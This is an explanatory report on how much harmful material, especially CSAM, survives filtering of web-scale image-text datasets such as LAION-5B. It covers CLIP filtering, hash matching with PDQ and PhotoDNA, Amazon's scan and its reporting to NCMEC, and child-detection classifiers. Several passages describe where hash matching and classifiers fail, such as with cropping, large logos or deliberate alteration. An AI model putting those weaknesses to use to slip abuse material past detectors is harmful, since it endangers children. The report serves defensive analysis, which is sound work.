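# How much harmful material survives filtering of web-scale image-text training data

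## What web-scale image-text datasets contain and how they are filtered

An image-text dataset is a collection of images, or links to images, each paired with text from the same web page. Developers use these datasets to train text-to-image models, or image generators, which produce a picture from a written description. They also use them to train vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together, for instance to describe a photograph or pick the caption that fits it. Both kinds of model need hundreds of millions of examples or more, which developers usually collect from the open web. The web contains pornography, racist imagery, private documents and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so a large enough crawl picks up some of each. Filters remove part of this material. The harmful images that remain, measured as a count or as a share of the dataset, are its residual contamination.

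Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders can inspect little of it. The large exception is LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION released in March 2022. It contains 5.85 billion image-text pairs: 2.32 billion with English text, 2.26 billion in other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not determine, often because the text was only the name of a product or place (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, *LAION-5B*, 2022). After a 2023 search found CSAM in the dataset, LAION repaired it, but the original release is still the best documented example of how people build such datasets.

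### From web page to training pair

The raw material came from Common Crawl, a public archive that has been copying web pages since 2008. LAION's software searched the code of the archived pages for images with alt text, a short description that a page's author can add for screen readers and search engines. No person or program had yet examined the images themselves. The software then identified the language of each text, and about 300 small rented machines downloaded the images. The first round of cleaning removed pairs with fewer than five characters of text or an image smaller than 5 kilobytes, along with files that looked malicious, oversized or redundant.

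LAION then made its main cut using CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI. CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and is trained to give matching images and text similar embeddings. For an image embedding *u* and a text embedding *v*, the cosine similarity *u·v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖) measures how closely their directions match. A value of 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, and values near 0 mean no relation. LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion images.

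The step that discarded nine images in ten tested whether the caption fit the picture, not whether either was harmful. A pornographic photograph with a caption that describes it plainly would do very well on this test. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2022) concede in *Appendix (LAION-5B)* that CLIP can also score a malicious description of an image higher than a harmless one, a worse problem that earlier critics had demonstrated. They add that nobody outside OpenAI can easily assess CLIP's biases, because its training data are private. Auditors have since measured what this kind of filtering keeps and drops.

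### A list of links

LAION published a long table. Each row holds an identifier, the web address of an image, its alt text, height and width, the CLIP similarity, and two scores between 0 and 1, one for the presence of a watermark and one for NSFW ("not safe for work") content, meaning pornographic or sexualised images. The table doesn't include the images themselves. According to LAION's *FAQ*, the organisation discarded them after computing the scores, and anyone who wants them must download them from the original sites. The team estimated that ten machines could download the whole set in a week.

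LAION-5B links to images on web pages that change and disappear, so two people who download the images a year apart end up with different datasets. The *Appendix (LAION-5B)* presents this as a privacy feature because a picture drops out of the dataset automatically if the site's owner deletes it. But the deletion only affects later downloads. Anyone who already downloaded the picture still has it, and models already trained on it don't change. LAION will also delete a link from its own copies on request, but it cannot remove the link from old releases that circulate as torrents.

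An auditor who searches a dataset today can check only the images whose links still work. Finding no harmful material therefore does not rule out that a model was trained on some, if its developer downloaded the images years earlier.

LAION answers "No" to the question of whether its datasets contain disturbing images, but adds that the links can lead to some. This is accurate for what LAION distributes, but anyone who downloads the linked images then has the disturbing ones on their own disks.

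### Removing and tagging

LAION tried to find illegal images from their CLIP embeddings and remove them. It tagged legal but offensive images instead of removing them, because Schuhmann and colleagues wanted to encourage research on cleaning datasets and preferred to let each user decide what to include.

NSFW tags don't remove any pairs from the dataset unless someone filters on them. When LAION contributors trained an image generator on about 25 million of the pairs, they skipped every pair labelled "NSFW" or "LIKELY" and searched the captions for common slurs, using a word list they described as far from comprehensive. Another user could set a looser cut-off or ignore the tags. The amount of harmful material in a model's training data may therefore differ from the amount in LAION-5B, and a statement that a dataset "has NSFW filtering" doesn't specify who applied the filter or at what score.

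The team's assessments of the tags conflict. In the main paper, the team warns that harmful images are likely to get through and that nobody should rely on the tags to make a "production-ready" subset. In the datasheet, a standard questionnaire about the dataset, it rules out putting any model trained on the data as it stands into production. Yet in the *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, the team writes that the tags catch almost all unsafe results in its search tool, and that this gives confidence that a generator trained on the data will not be unexpectedly unsafe. The warnings are better supported, since a search tool shows users only the results of the queries they thought to try.

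Subsets of LAION-5B were used to train Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, whereas a closed-weight model is available only through its owner's service, where the owner can screen requests and results. The most common alteration is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning limits what cleaning the original dataset can achieve. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, that offenders fine-tune open models on CSAM and that most AI-generated abuse material now comes from such models.

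### Four kinds of harmful material

"Harmful" covers several kinds of material that have little in common for filtering purposes. They differ in base rate (the share of all images in the dataset that are harmful in that way) and in the kind of test that can find them.

CSAM is rare compared with ordinary pornography, and it is illegal to possess in most countries. Known CSAM consists of images that an authorised body has verified and fingerprinted, so a computer can look for matches without anyone viewing the images. Novel CSAM has no fingerprint on file, so finding it requires a classifier, a model that scores an image for a category. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet describes a police database of millions of known files that border officers can check a phone against in about 15 seconds. This check would not detect newly made abuse images, because they are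 not in the database.

Adult pornography is mostly legal and much more common than child sexual abuse material. LAION's detector flagged 3% of images as NSFW, or roughly 175 million pairs. Classifiers are used to detect both kinds of material, but researchers can lawfully view adult pornography to correct the classifiers' mistakes.

Hateful material is harder to identify because the hatred may be in the caption, in the picture, or only in the combination. LAION tagged images with Q16, a CLIP-based classifier for broadly inappropriate content. The most frequent concepts in the English images it flagged included weapons, murder, slavery and racism, but it also flagged Halloween costumes and zombies. A base rate for hateful imagery therefore depends heavily on what counts as hateful, which Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge varies between cultures.

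Private material includes faces, medical images and identity documents. Software can easily detect a face but cannot tell from the pixels whether the person agreed to the upload, so a face detector would flag a huge number of unobjectionable photographs. LAION notified nobody, so to have their material removed, people have to know the dataset exists, search it themselves and fill in a removal form.

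### Measuring a filter

A detector can miss harmful images or flag harmless ones, so describing its errors takes several numbers. For example, suppose 30 of 1,000 images are pornographic, a base rate of 3%, and a detector flags 106 of the 1,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Harmless | 77 | 893 | 970 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful images that the detector flags, here 29 of 30, or 97%. The miss rate is the share of harmful images it doesn't flag, 3%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images it flags, 77 of 970, or 8%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful, 29 of 106, or 27%. If the user deletes every flagged image, the remaining 894 include one harmful image, a residual contamination of about 0.11%.

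The detector in the table does well on the first three measures, but nearly three quarters of the images it flags are harmless. The base rate of harmful images is so low that the 8% of harmless images it flags outnumber the 97% of harmful images it catches. Precision falls further as harmful images become rarer.

*Appendix (LAION-5B)* reports testing an NSFW classifier on 3,000 pornographic or sexualised images and 2,000 safe ones, all checked by hand. The classifier caught 96.45% of the pornographic or sexualised images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones, so about 95% of the images it flagged were correctly flagged. This precision would be lower on the web, where a much smaller share of images are pornographic or sexualised, and more of the flagged images would therefore be safe.

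A detector that wrongly flags 8% of safe images should flag at least 8% of the whole dataset, but LAION's tags mark only 3%. The most likely explanation is that the test figures come from the team's first classifier, which it later replaced with a simpler one that works on CLIP embeddings. The test set may also have produced unusually many false positives, since half of its safe images were drawings. In either case, 96.45% is not a reliable estimate of the recall of the tags that LAION distributed.

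### Who may look at the evidence

LAION's members could measure recall for pornography by collecting thousands of pornographic images and checking them by eye, but doing the same for CSAM is a crime.

Kale and colleagues describe what different groups may do with CSAM, mainly under US law. The public may not access it and cannot obtain the fingerprints of known images. AI developers can get the fingerprints, but with narrow exceptions they may not view the images or train on them. A company may sometimes be allowed to compute embeddings from CSAM it has detected on its own platform and use those to train a detector. Reporting hotlines, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, may hold the material, train detectors on it, and give other institutions secure, limited access for that purpose. They may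 not generate it, so they cannot test what an image generator can produce. Police may do all of these things but often lack the money or expertise.

Even lawful possession of CSAM is subject to conditions. US Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) requires an online service that reports CSAM to preserve the contents of the report for a year. The service may keep them longer only to reduce or prevent the sexual exploitation of children online, and must follow a federal cybersecurity standard while storing them.

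This makes a detector's recall harder to measure than its precision. To measure precision, a developer can send flagged images to a hotline, which can confirm or reject them. Measuring recall requires a count of the harmful images the detector missed, so somebody has to search the unflagged images or assemble a test set of confirmed abuse images. Kale and colleagues point out that no standard test sets of this kind exist because access to the images is illegal. Recall determines how much harmful material remains after filtering, so most outsiders have no lawful way to check a developer's claim to have filtered out CSAM.

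Testing the finished model instead is restricted by the same laws, because deliberately generating CSAM is a crime in both the United States and Britain. Some developers test with stand-in concepts, and others avoid such tests. Writing as a Home Office minister, Hanson (2025) accepted in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law blocked companies from testing for CSAM or exposed them to serious legal risk, and that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed. Britain's 2026 Act introduced a "technology testing defence", under which the responsible minister can now permit chosen organisations to carry out such tests.

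Stanford researchers have asked the US Congress for a comparable safe harbor, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. A July 2025 Senate bill would have the federal standards institute write a framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in training data. *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), from the office of Senator John Cornyn, one of the sponsors, describes the aim as removing *known* material, for which developers can already get fingerprints.

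## Finding known illegal images by hash matching

To remove known CSAM from a dataset, a developer needs software that turns an image into a fingerprint, or hash, and a list of the hashes of confirmed abuse images. The software and the list often come from different suppliers, and OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, has a separate directory for each. Meta publishes its hashing software, PDQ, for anyone to use, while Microsoft requires a licence for PhotoDNA. The lists come from hotlines such as NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). NCMEC's analysts look at an image at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

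The developer then downloads every image in the dataset, hashes it and compares the result with the list. If the hashes tolerate small changes, the developer must also set a threshold, the largest difference that still counts as a match. The developer removes matching images from the dataset and reports them. US companies must report to NCMEC any suspected CSAM they become aware of, and NCMEC needs to know where an image came from to request its removal.

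### Exact and perceptual hashes

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, is always the same for identical files, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, according to the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. An exact match is therefore very strong evidence that a file is the one on the list. But websites routinely recompress and resize uploaded pictures, so a web crawl will contain many copies that exact matching cannot find.

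A perceptual hash is computed from the picture as it appears on the screen, and similar pictures get similar hashes. It takes longer to compute than an MD5 hash, because the software has to open and process each image. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) reports a laptop test in which MD5 hashes took at most 0.02 seconds each for 90% of files, while PDQ, a perceptual hash, mostly took up to about 0.08 seconds. At 0.08 seconds an image, one such laptop would need about 15 years to hash the 5.85 billion images of LAION-5B, and 300 laptops would need 18 days. Anyone with the budget to train a model on the images could afford this.

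### How PDQ turns an image into 256 bits

Meta, then called Facebook, released PDQ in 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits pHash, an older open-source method, as the inspiration for PDQ. The steps below follow pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), an independent implementation of Meta's specification. The colour weights in step 2 come from another independent implementation, mtrnord.blog's *pdq hasher.go*.

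1. Shrink the image to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
2. Replace each pixel's colour with one brightness value, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. A pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50 becomes 124.2.
3. Blur the result and shrink it to a grid of 64 × 64 values.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns. Keep the strengths, or coefficients, of a 16 × 16 block of the broadest patterns.
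5. Find the median of these 256 coefficients. Write 1 for each coefficient above the median and 0 for each of the others.

Step 2 discards colour, and steps 3 and 4 discard fine detail. The remaining 256 bits describe the coarse arrangement of light and dark, which recompression barely changes.

The difference between two hashes is their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which their bits differ. Here is an invented example with eight coefficients instead of 256:

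| | Coefficients | Median | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, −3, 7, 0.5, −9, 4, −1, 2 | 1.25 | 10100101 |
| Recompressed copy | 11.6, −3.2, 7.1, 1.6, −8.8, 4.1, −1.1, 1.4 | 1.5 | 10110100 |

All eight coefficients changed a little, but only the two closest to the median crossed it, so the Hamming distance is 2. Half the coefficients lie above the median by definition, so when one rises above it, another has to fall below. This is why distances between PDQ hashes are nearly always even. When Dalins and colleagues converted images to other file formats, 94.85% of the copies had a distance of 0 from the original, 5.01% had a distance of 2, and none had a distance of 1.

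Meta's specification recommends counting two full hashes as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer of their 256 bits. Hashes of two unrelated images should differ in about half the bits, or 128. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) confirmed this average for most sets of images, with a standard deviation of about 8 bits. The threshold is about 12 standard deviations below that average, so if the bits were independent coin tosses, accidental matches would essentially never happen.

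Hashes of real photographs are less random than coin tosses. Among the recompressed images in the 2022 tests, the closest pair of supposedly unrelated pictures differed in only 64 bits, and random bits would come that close less than once in a quadrillion pairs. Some close pairs may show similar scenes. Dalins and colleagues found that certain bits were 1 more often than others in abuse images, and suggested that pictures of one genre share a composition, as passport photos all show a head and shoulders against a flat background. Accidental matches are therefore most likely between pictures of the same kind.

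PDQ also gives each image a quality score from 0 to 100. The specification recommends discarding hashes that score 49 or less, because nearly featureless or tiny images produce unreliable hashes. Discarding these hashes leaves their images unchecked, so developers who do this should count those images separately.

### How much a copy can change

The 2022 tests also compared images with altered copies of themselves. The averages below are converted from shares of the hash into bits.

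| Change | Average distance from the original |
|---|---|
| Recompressed | 2 |
| Resized | 6 |
| Reduced to a thumbnail | 18 |
| Watermarked | 26 |
| Cropped | 83 |
| Unrelated image, for comparison | 128 |

With a threshold of 31, PDQ would find nearly all of the recompressed and resized copies and most of the thumbnails. It would miss most cropped copies, and it would miss a sizeable minority of watermarked copies because their hash distances are close to the threshold.

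Dalins and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Australian Federal Police, got similar results in 2019 on 225,887 abuse images from real investigations. PDQ matched 99.96% of the images after a change of file format. It missed just over half after the team added a large opaque logo, which they called an extreme case. PDQ can also produce hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of an image, and these extra hashes brought cropped copies somewhat closer to the original. To catch cropped copies this way, a developer would still have to raise the threshold to nearly 60, which would slow searches and produce more false positives.

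Websites and ordinary users make all these changes without trying to hide anything. People who deliberately alter an image to avoid detection can often succeed, because perceptual hashes are designed to withstand ordinary processing, not attacks.

### What is public about PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA is older and more widely used than PDQ. Microsoft developed it in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid and donated it to NCMEC. Auditors have used it on LAION-5B. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, but outsiders have obtained a leaked copy of the software, which computes a hash for any image without showing how.

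*Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs the software's likely procedure from presentations and papers. PhotoDNA converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 × 26 pixels. It then divides the result into 36 overlapping squares of 6 × 6 pixels and, for each square, separately adds up the rises and falls in brightness, horizontally and vertically. This gives four numbers per square, or 144 in all, each between 0 and 255.

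Most users seem to compare two of these hashes by their Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their 144 numbers. A distance of 150 corresponds to a typical difference of 12.5 in each number. Microsoft has published no official threshold, and the same software will remove different images at different thresholds, so "we scanned with PhotoDNA" does not fully describe a scan.

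Microsoft states that nobody can recreate an image from its PhotoDNA hash. Steinebach mentions more recent experiments that did reconstruct images from hashes, but it is unclear how much of each reconstruction came from the hash and how much from the reconstructing system's training data.

### Measured error rates

In 2024 Steinebach recommended a PhotoDNA threshold between 150 and 175. He tested PhotoDNA on recompressed, resized and cropped copies of 2,000 similar-looking photographs of cheerleaders. It matched about 98.7% of the recompressed and resized copies at a threshold of 150 and about 99.6% at 175, with no false matches at either. The match rate fell sharply with larger crops. Steinebach warned that a service checking billions of images might need a lower threshold.

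Two years later, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested the leaked software in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, with much worse results. They used 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, at least 4,629 of which are identical or nearly identical to another in the collection. PhotoDNA missed about 24% of these at a threshold of 150 and about 18% at 175.

Steinebach made his own copies, applying one or two simple operations to each, while Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used pairs that were already in the collection, including pictures with different filters and separate shots in almost the same pose. Someone who scans for listed images may not expect to find the next photograph from the same session, so 24% probably overstates the miss rate for true copies. But a picture that has circulated on the web for years has usually been edited more than once, so a 1% miss rate is probably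 too low. Neither study used abuse images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold them for help, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also counted false matches. One pair of different-looking faces matched at a threshold of 150, and 32 pairs matched at 175. In 2023, the European Commission repeated a claim that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is at most one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the claim to a 2019 report by Farid that doesn't explain the method, and they concluded that the real rate is many orders of magnitude higher.

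The size of the gap depends on whether one counts comparisons or images scanned. About 200,000 photographs form roughly 20 billion pairs, so one false match among them is a rate of one in 20 billion comparisons, which is not far from the claim. But checking a single image against NCMEC's list takes 12.1 million comparisons. At one false match per 20 billion comparisons, about one image in 1,600 would match something on the list by accident, or roughly 600,000 in every billion scanned. At a threshold of 175, the same calculation gives about 20 million in every billion.

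These figures are pessimistic for a general web crawl because the test photographs were all faces, and an equally large set of pictures without people produced no false matches. The estimate for 150 is also based on a single pair, and NCMEC's list includes hashes of videos. Still, the figures show why a threshold that works well on a few thousand images can produce many false positives at web scale. Raising the threshold from 150 to 175 found about six more of every hundred near-duplicates but multiplied the false matches by 32.

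### Images that are on no list

All these miss rates are for images whose originals the tester already had. A hash scan also misses every abuse image that is not on the list. If *c* is the share of abuse images in the dataset that are on the list, and *m* is the share of those that the software matches, then

recall = *c* × *m*.

If 60% of the abuse images are on the hash list and the software matches 95% of those, recall is 57%. Perfect matching would raise it only to 60%, because finding unlisted images takes a classifier. A developer can truthfully report a 99% match rate on listed images without knowing anything about unlisted ones.

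Nobody knows *c* for a web crawl, but the hotlines' statistics give some idea of it. Of the 29.4 million images that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025, only 13.9 million were unique, and images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Images that circulate this widely are the most likely to reach a hotline and be added to a list, so hash matching is good at finding them.

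Hash lists also go out of date quickly, because new images appear all the time. The IWF assessed 514,831 images and videos of abuse in 2025, of which 317,101 (62%) were newly identified, according to its *All-time hash data*. That percentage doesn't measure how much circulating material the list misses, because the IWF doesn't need to reassess exact duplicates of files it has already hashed. The IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* gives a total of 3,224,085 hashes, so roughly a tenth of the list may be less than a year old. A developer who last scanned a dataset years ago should scan it again with a current list, and can raise *c* further by using the lists of several hotlines.

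### Amazon's million reports

Amazon's 2025 scan of its AI training data is the best-documented example of using a loose threshold at this scale. Amazon reports on its transparency page that it compared "billions of pieces of publicly available content" with hashes of known CSAM and flagged 1,098,047 items. It removed all of them before training its models and reported them to NCMEC. A spokesperson said the company had deliberately used "an over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives.

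In an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) wrote that human reviewers had since confirmed 4,376 of the items as CSAM and that it had retracted the other 1,093,671 reports, or 99.60% of the total. The scan's precision was 0.4%, but its false positive rate was also very low. Even if "billions" means only two billion, the scan wrongly flagged fewer than 6 in every 10,000 harmless items. Listed abuse images were so rare, at most about two per million items, that false positives outnumbered them 250 to one.

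This threshold is easy to defend for cleaning training data. Amazon lost about a million harmless items out of billions, which would hardly affect a model, and it should have caught more of the altered copies that a strict threshold misses. But the looser threshold raised only *m*. It couldn't find images that were on no list, so 4,376 is a minimum for the number of abuse images in the data.

A matching threshold that works well for deleting images can work poorly for reporting them. Amazon sent about 5% of the 21.3 million reports that NCMEC received in 2025, and nearly all of Amazon's were wrong. In its photo storage service, Amazon has people verify matches before it reports them. If it had done the same with training data, it could have deleted a million items and reported a few thousand.

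#### How the reports became "AI-generated" images

The public first heard about these reports through misleading coverage. In July 2025 The New York Times wrote that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon. The newspaper corrected the story a day later to say the number also included attempts to make such images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction still didn't explain what most of the reports were.

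In January 2026, a Bloomberg investigation, republished in The Star as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, quoted Amazon as saying that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The reports came from matching training data against hashes of images of real victims. At least 78% of the "AI-related" reports from that half-year therefore involved no AI-generated images.

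In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn attributes the confusion to NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Companies tick it for AI-generated images, for users' requests for such images, and for old photographs they find in training data. Pfefferkorn at first took all 380,000 reports to be real matches with known CSAM, then added in an update that many were probably false. Amazon's review later showed that almost none of the year's reports concerned CSAM of any kind.

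Many of the remaining AI-related reports from 2025 do involve offenders using AI. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), more than 7,000 involved users who made or possessed AI-generated CSAM, more than 30,000 involved attempts to make it from uploaded images and text prompts, and more than 145,000 involved people who used AI tools to alter abuse images.

#### What NCMEC and Amazon disagree about

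NCMEC complained mainly that it could not act on the reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs its reporting line, told Bloomberg that they contained almost nothing about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. According to Pfefferkorn's correspondence with NCMEC, the reports included neither the file nor its hash, and NCMEC learned about the false positives only about a week before the Bloomberg story. The Washington Times (2026) reported that NCMEC later told Grassley "zero reports" from Amazon's AI division in 2025 had been useful to law enforcement.

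Amazon replied that the data came from third parties and that it didn't have the details NCMEC wanted. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it had told NCMEC this in 2024, when it set up a separate channel for these reports so they wouldn't dilute its other reports. It described its scanning as deliberately cautious.

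Amazon's explanation covers only part of the complaint. In April 2026 it gave NCMEC web addresses for confirmed images where it had them, so it could trace the origin of at least some. Amazon could also have explained, without information from third parties, that the reports came from a hash scan with a loose threshold. Pfefferkorn argues that this explanation would have prevented months of confusion. She also blames NCMEC for a reporting form that gave no way to distinguish these cases. NCMEC replied that it is modernising its reporting system, but that the quality of a report is limited by the information a company chooses to include.

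Amazon says it has since added filters that substantially reduce false positives. NCMEC has told Grassley that all the companies he questioned, including Amazon, now send it more useful reports, according to *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Other developers also scan their training data. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported potential CSAM, while Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data. NCMEC counted more than 12,000 such reports in 2025 from companies other than Amazon. These numbers don't measure how clean each company's data are. A company may report nothing because its data contain no listed images, because its threshold is strict, or because its list is short or outdated. To judge a claim that a dataset is free of known CSAM, a reader needs to know which lists the developer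 used and when, which hash and threshold it chose, and how many images it could not hash.

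## Flagging unknown images with classifiers

A classifier scores an image by how closely it resembles labelled examples, so it can flag an abuse image that is on no hash list. It also makes mistakes about content, such as taking a statue for a nude or a young-looking adult for a child.

### From embedding to score

A common design starts from an image's embedding, usually one computed by CLIP or a similar model. The developer collects images that people have labelled safe or NSFW, computes their embeddings, and lets software fit a weight to each number until the NSFW images score high and the safe ones low. For an embedding *x*, weights *w* and a constant *b*, the simplest version computes

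score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w·x* + *b*)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. Take an invented embedding of only three numbers, (0.6, −0.2, 0.5), with weights (3, −1, 2) and *b* = −1.5. The weighted sum is 1.8 + 0.2 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. A second image at (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) has a sum of −1.5 and scores 0.18. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and many classifiers stack several layers of such sums.

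Pornography is much rarer on the web than in the classifier's training images, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of web images with that score are pornographic.

The developer picks a cut-off and removes every image that scores above it. For example, four pornographic images might score 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.20, while six harmless ones score 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02.

| Cut-off | Pornographic images flagged | Harmless images flagged |
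|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.15 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |

Every row uses the same classifier. A cut-off of zero gives 100% recall but deletes the whole dataset, so recall is informative only alongside the false positive rate at the same cut-off.

Classifiers of this kind are popular because they need little computation. Most of the work is in computing the embedding, and LAION had already done that for every pair to compare images with captions. The drawback is that the embedding is the classifier's only input. CLIP was trained to match pictures to captions, so a detail that captions rarely mention may barely change the embedding, and two images with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same score.

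### LAION's detector and Q16

LAION's 2022 NSFW detector is a small network of this type. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.x used the detector to exclude high-scoring images from the training data, but that others later got the models to generate sexually explicit pictures.

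Q16, LAION's classifier for inappropriate content, needs far fewer training examples. Its makers tuned two reference points in CLIP's embedding space, one for inappropriate images and one for acceptable ones, using photographs that volunteers had rated for moral content. A new image gets the label of the point closer to its embedding. The name comes from question 16 of the standard dataset questionnaire, which asks whether the data might offend, insult, threaten or distress viewers.

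Q16 covers a much broader category than hateful images, which is why it flagged both racism and Halloween costumes in LAION-5B. It also scores the picture without its caption, so an ordinary portrait with a racist caption can pass. Q16 is useful for selecting images for human review, but as an automatic filter it would remove a good deal of war photography and historical images along with the abuse.

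### Nudity plus age

LAION's detector cannot distinguish child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from adult pornography. A developer who wants to separate them can either use a classifier trained on real CSAM or build a proxy from lawful material, which flags an image when a nudity detector finds nudity and an age estimator finds a child.

The proxy follows the legal definition fairly closely. Creţu and colleagues point out that US law defines CSAM by two elements, sexually explicit conduct and a person under 18, and that software can look for each separately. But nudity is not the same as sexually explicit conduct, so a family photograph of a toddler in the bath would set off both detectors, while an abuse image in which the child is clothed might set off only one.

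A developer who only wants to clean training data doesn't need to detect both children and sexual content. Deleting every image of a child would remove all CSAM, as would deleting every sexual image. Child-safety organisations, including Thorn, recommend removing images of children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual content, partly because a generator may combine the two even if it was never trained on an abuse image. Creţu and colleagues tested removing images of children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". They write that OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the organisations' recommendations.

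### How well software finds children

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detection methods on two hand-labelled sets of images. The first has 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a dataset of web images with cleaned-up captions, including 1,675 that show a child. The second has 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a collection of LAION images with visible faces, including 237 that show a child. The team left out 78 images the labellers disagreed on. They counted drawings, sculptures and partial views of children as showing a child, because a generator could learn a child's shape from a statue and combine it with skin learned elsewhere.

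Some methods use only the picture. Age estimators estimate the age of each face and flag the image if the youngest person appears to be under 18. Another method is to ask LLaVA, an open-weight vision-language model, whether the picture contains a child. Other methods use only the caption, with either lists of up to 556 words and spellings or DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. The best results came from flagging an image if either the picture or the caption suggested a child.

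| Test set | Best method using | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption: DeepSeek-V3 | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| CC3M | Image: LLaVA | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M | Both: LLaVA and word list | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face | Caption: DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| LAION-Face | Image: Amazon Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
| LAION-Face | Both: Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

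Adding the caption raised recall by about six percentage points on both sets. On CC3M it found about 100 more child images but wrongly flagged about 2,000 more pictures, or 20 false positives for each extra child image. On LAION-Face the ratio was about seven to one. Most of the difference probably comes from the word list, which matches strings of letters anywhere in a caption. For example, "brat" matches "celebration", a mistake that a language model is unlikely to make.

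The LAION-Face results also show that a second detector can add nearly all of its false positives while catching fewer of the missed children than expected. Rekognition missed 13.9% of the children and DeepSeek-V3 missed 32.5%. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss 13.9% × 32.5% = 4.5%. They missed 7.6%, so images in which children were hard to spot also tended to have uninformative captions. Their false positives hardly overlapped, and the combined false positive rate was 13.3%, close to the 13.6% expected from independent errors.

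#### Why some published recall figures are higher

Other teams have reported very different numbers for similar tools. In an earlier test on web images, two commercial products found at most 75.3% of the children, while a team studying children's privacy got 99.0% from a vision-language model. Creţu and colleagues attribute the second figure to an easier test, which excluded drawings and covered only child images whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family". Those captions describe the picture unusually well, and such pictures are probably easier to recognise. The meaning of a 99% recall figure for harmful images therefore depends on how the testers found the images. If they used a keyword search, the figure applies only to images that such a search can find.

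#### What it costs to run

LLaVA with the word list took 0.17 seconds per image, and Rekognition with DeepSeek-V3 took 7.5 seconds. Processing LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, one image at a time would take about 10 years with the first method and 476 with the second. LLaVA runs on the developer's own machines, so adding machines would shorten the run, but DeepSeek limits how fast customers can send requests. The slower method would also have cost an estimated $23,400 for LAION-Face and at least ten times as much for LAION-2B-en.

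Creţu and colleagues therefore cleaned both datasets with LLaVA and the word list. Cleaning LAION-Face took nine days on eight high-end graphics processors (GPUs). At the same rate, LAION-2B-en would take about seven weeks on 100 GPUs. A large company can afford that, but a volunteer project like LAION would struggle to.

#### How many children remained

The team estimated how many child images survived filtering by multiplying the number of images by the share that show a child and by the filter's miss rate. The last row of this table and the number of child images before filtering can be calculated from the published figures.

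| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2,267,817 | 34,325,695 |
| Child images before filtering | about 161,000 | about 4.1 million |
| Recall of the filter | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of all images removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
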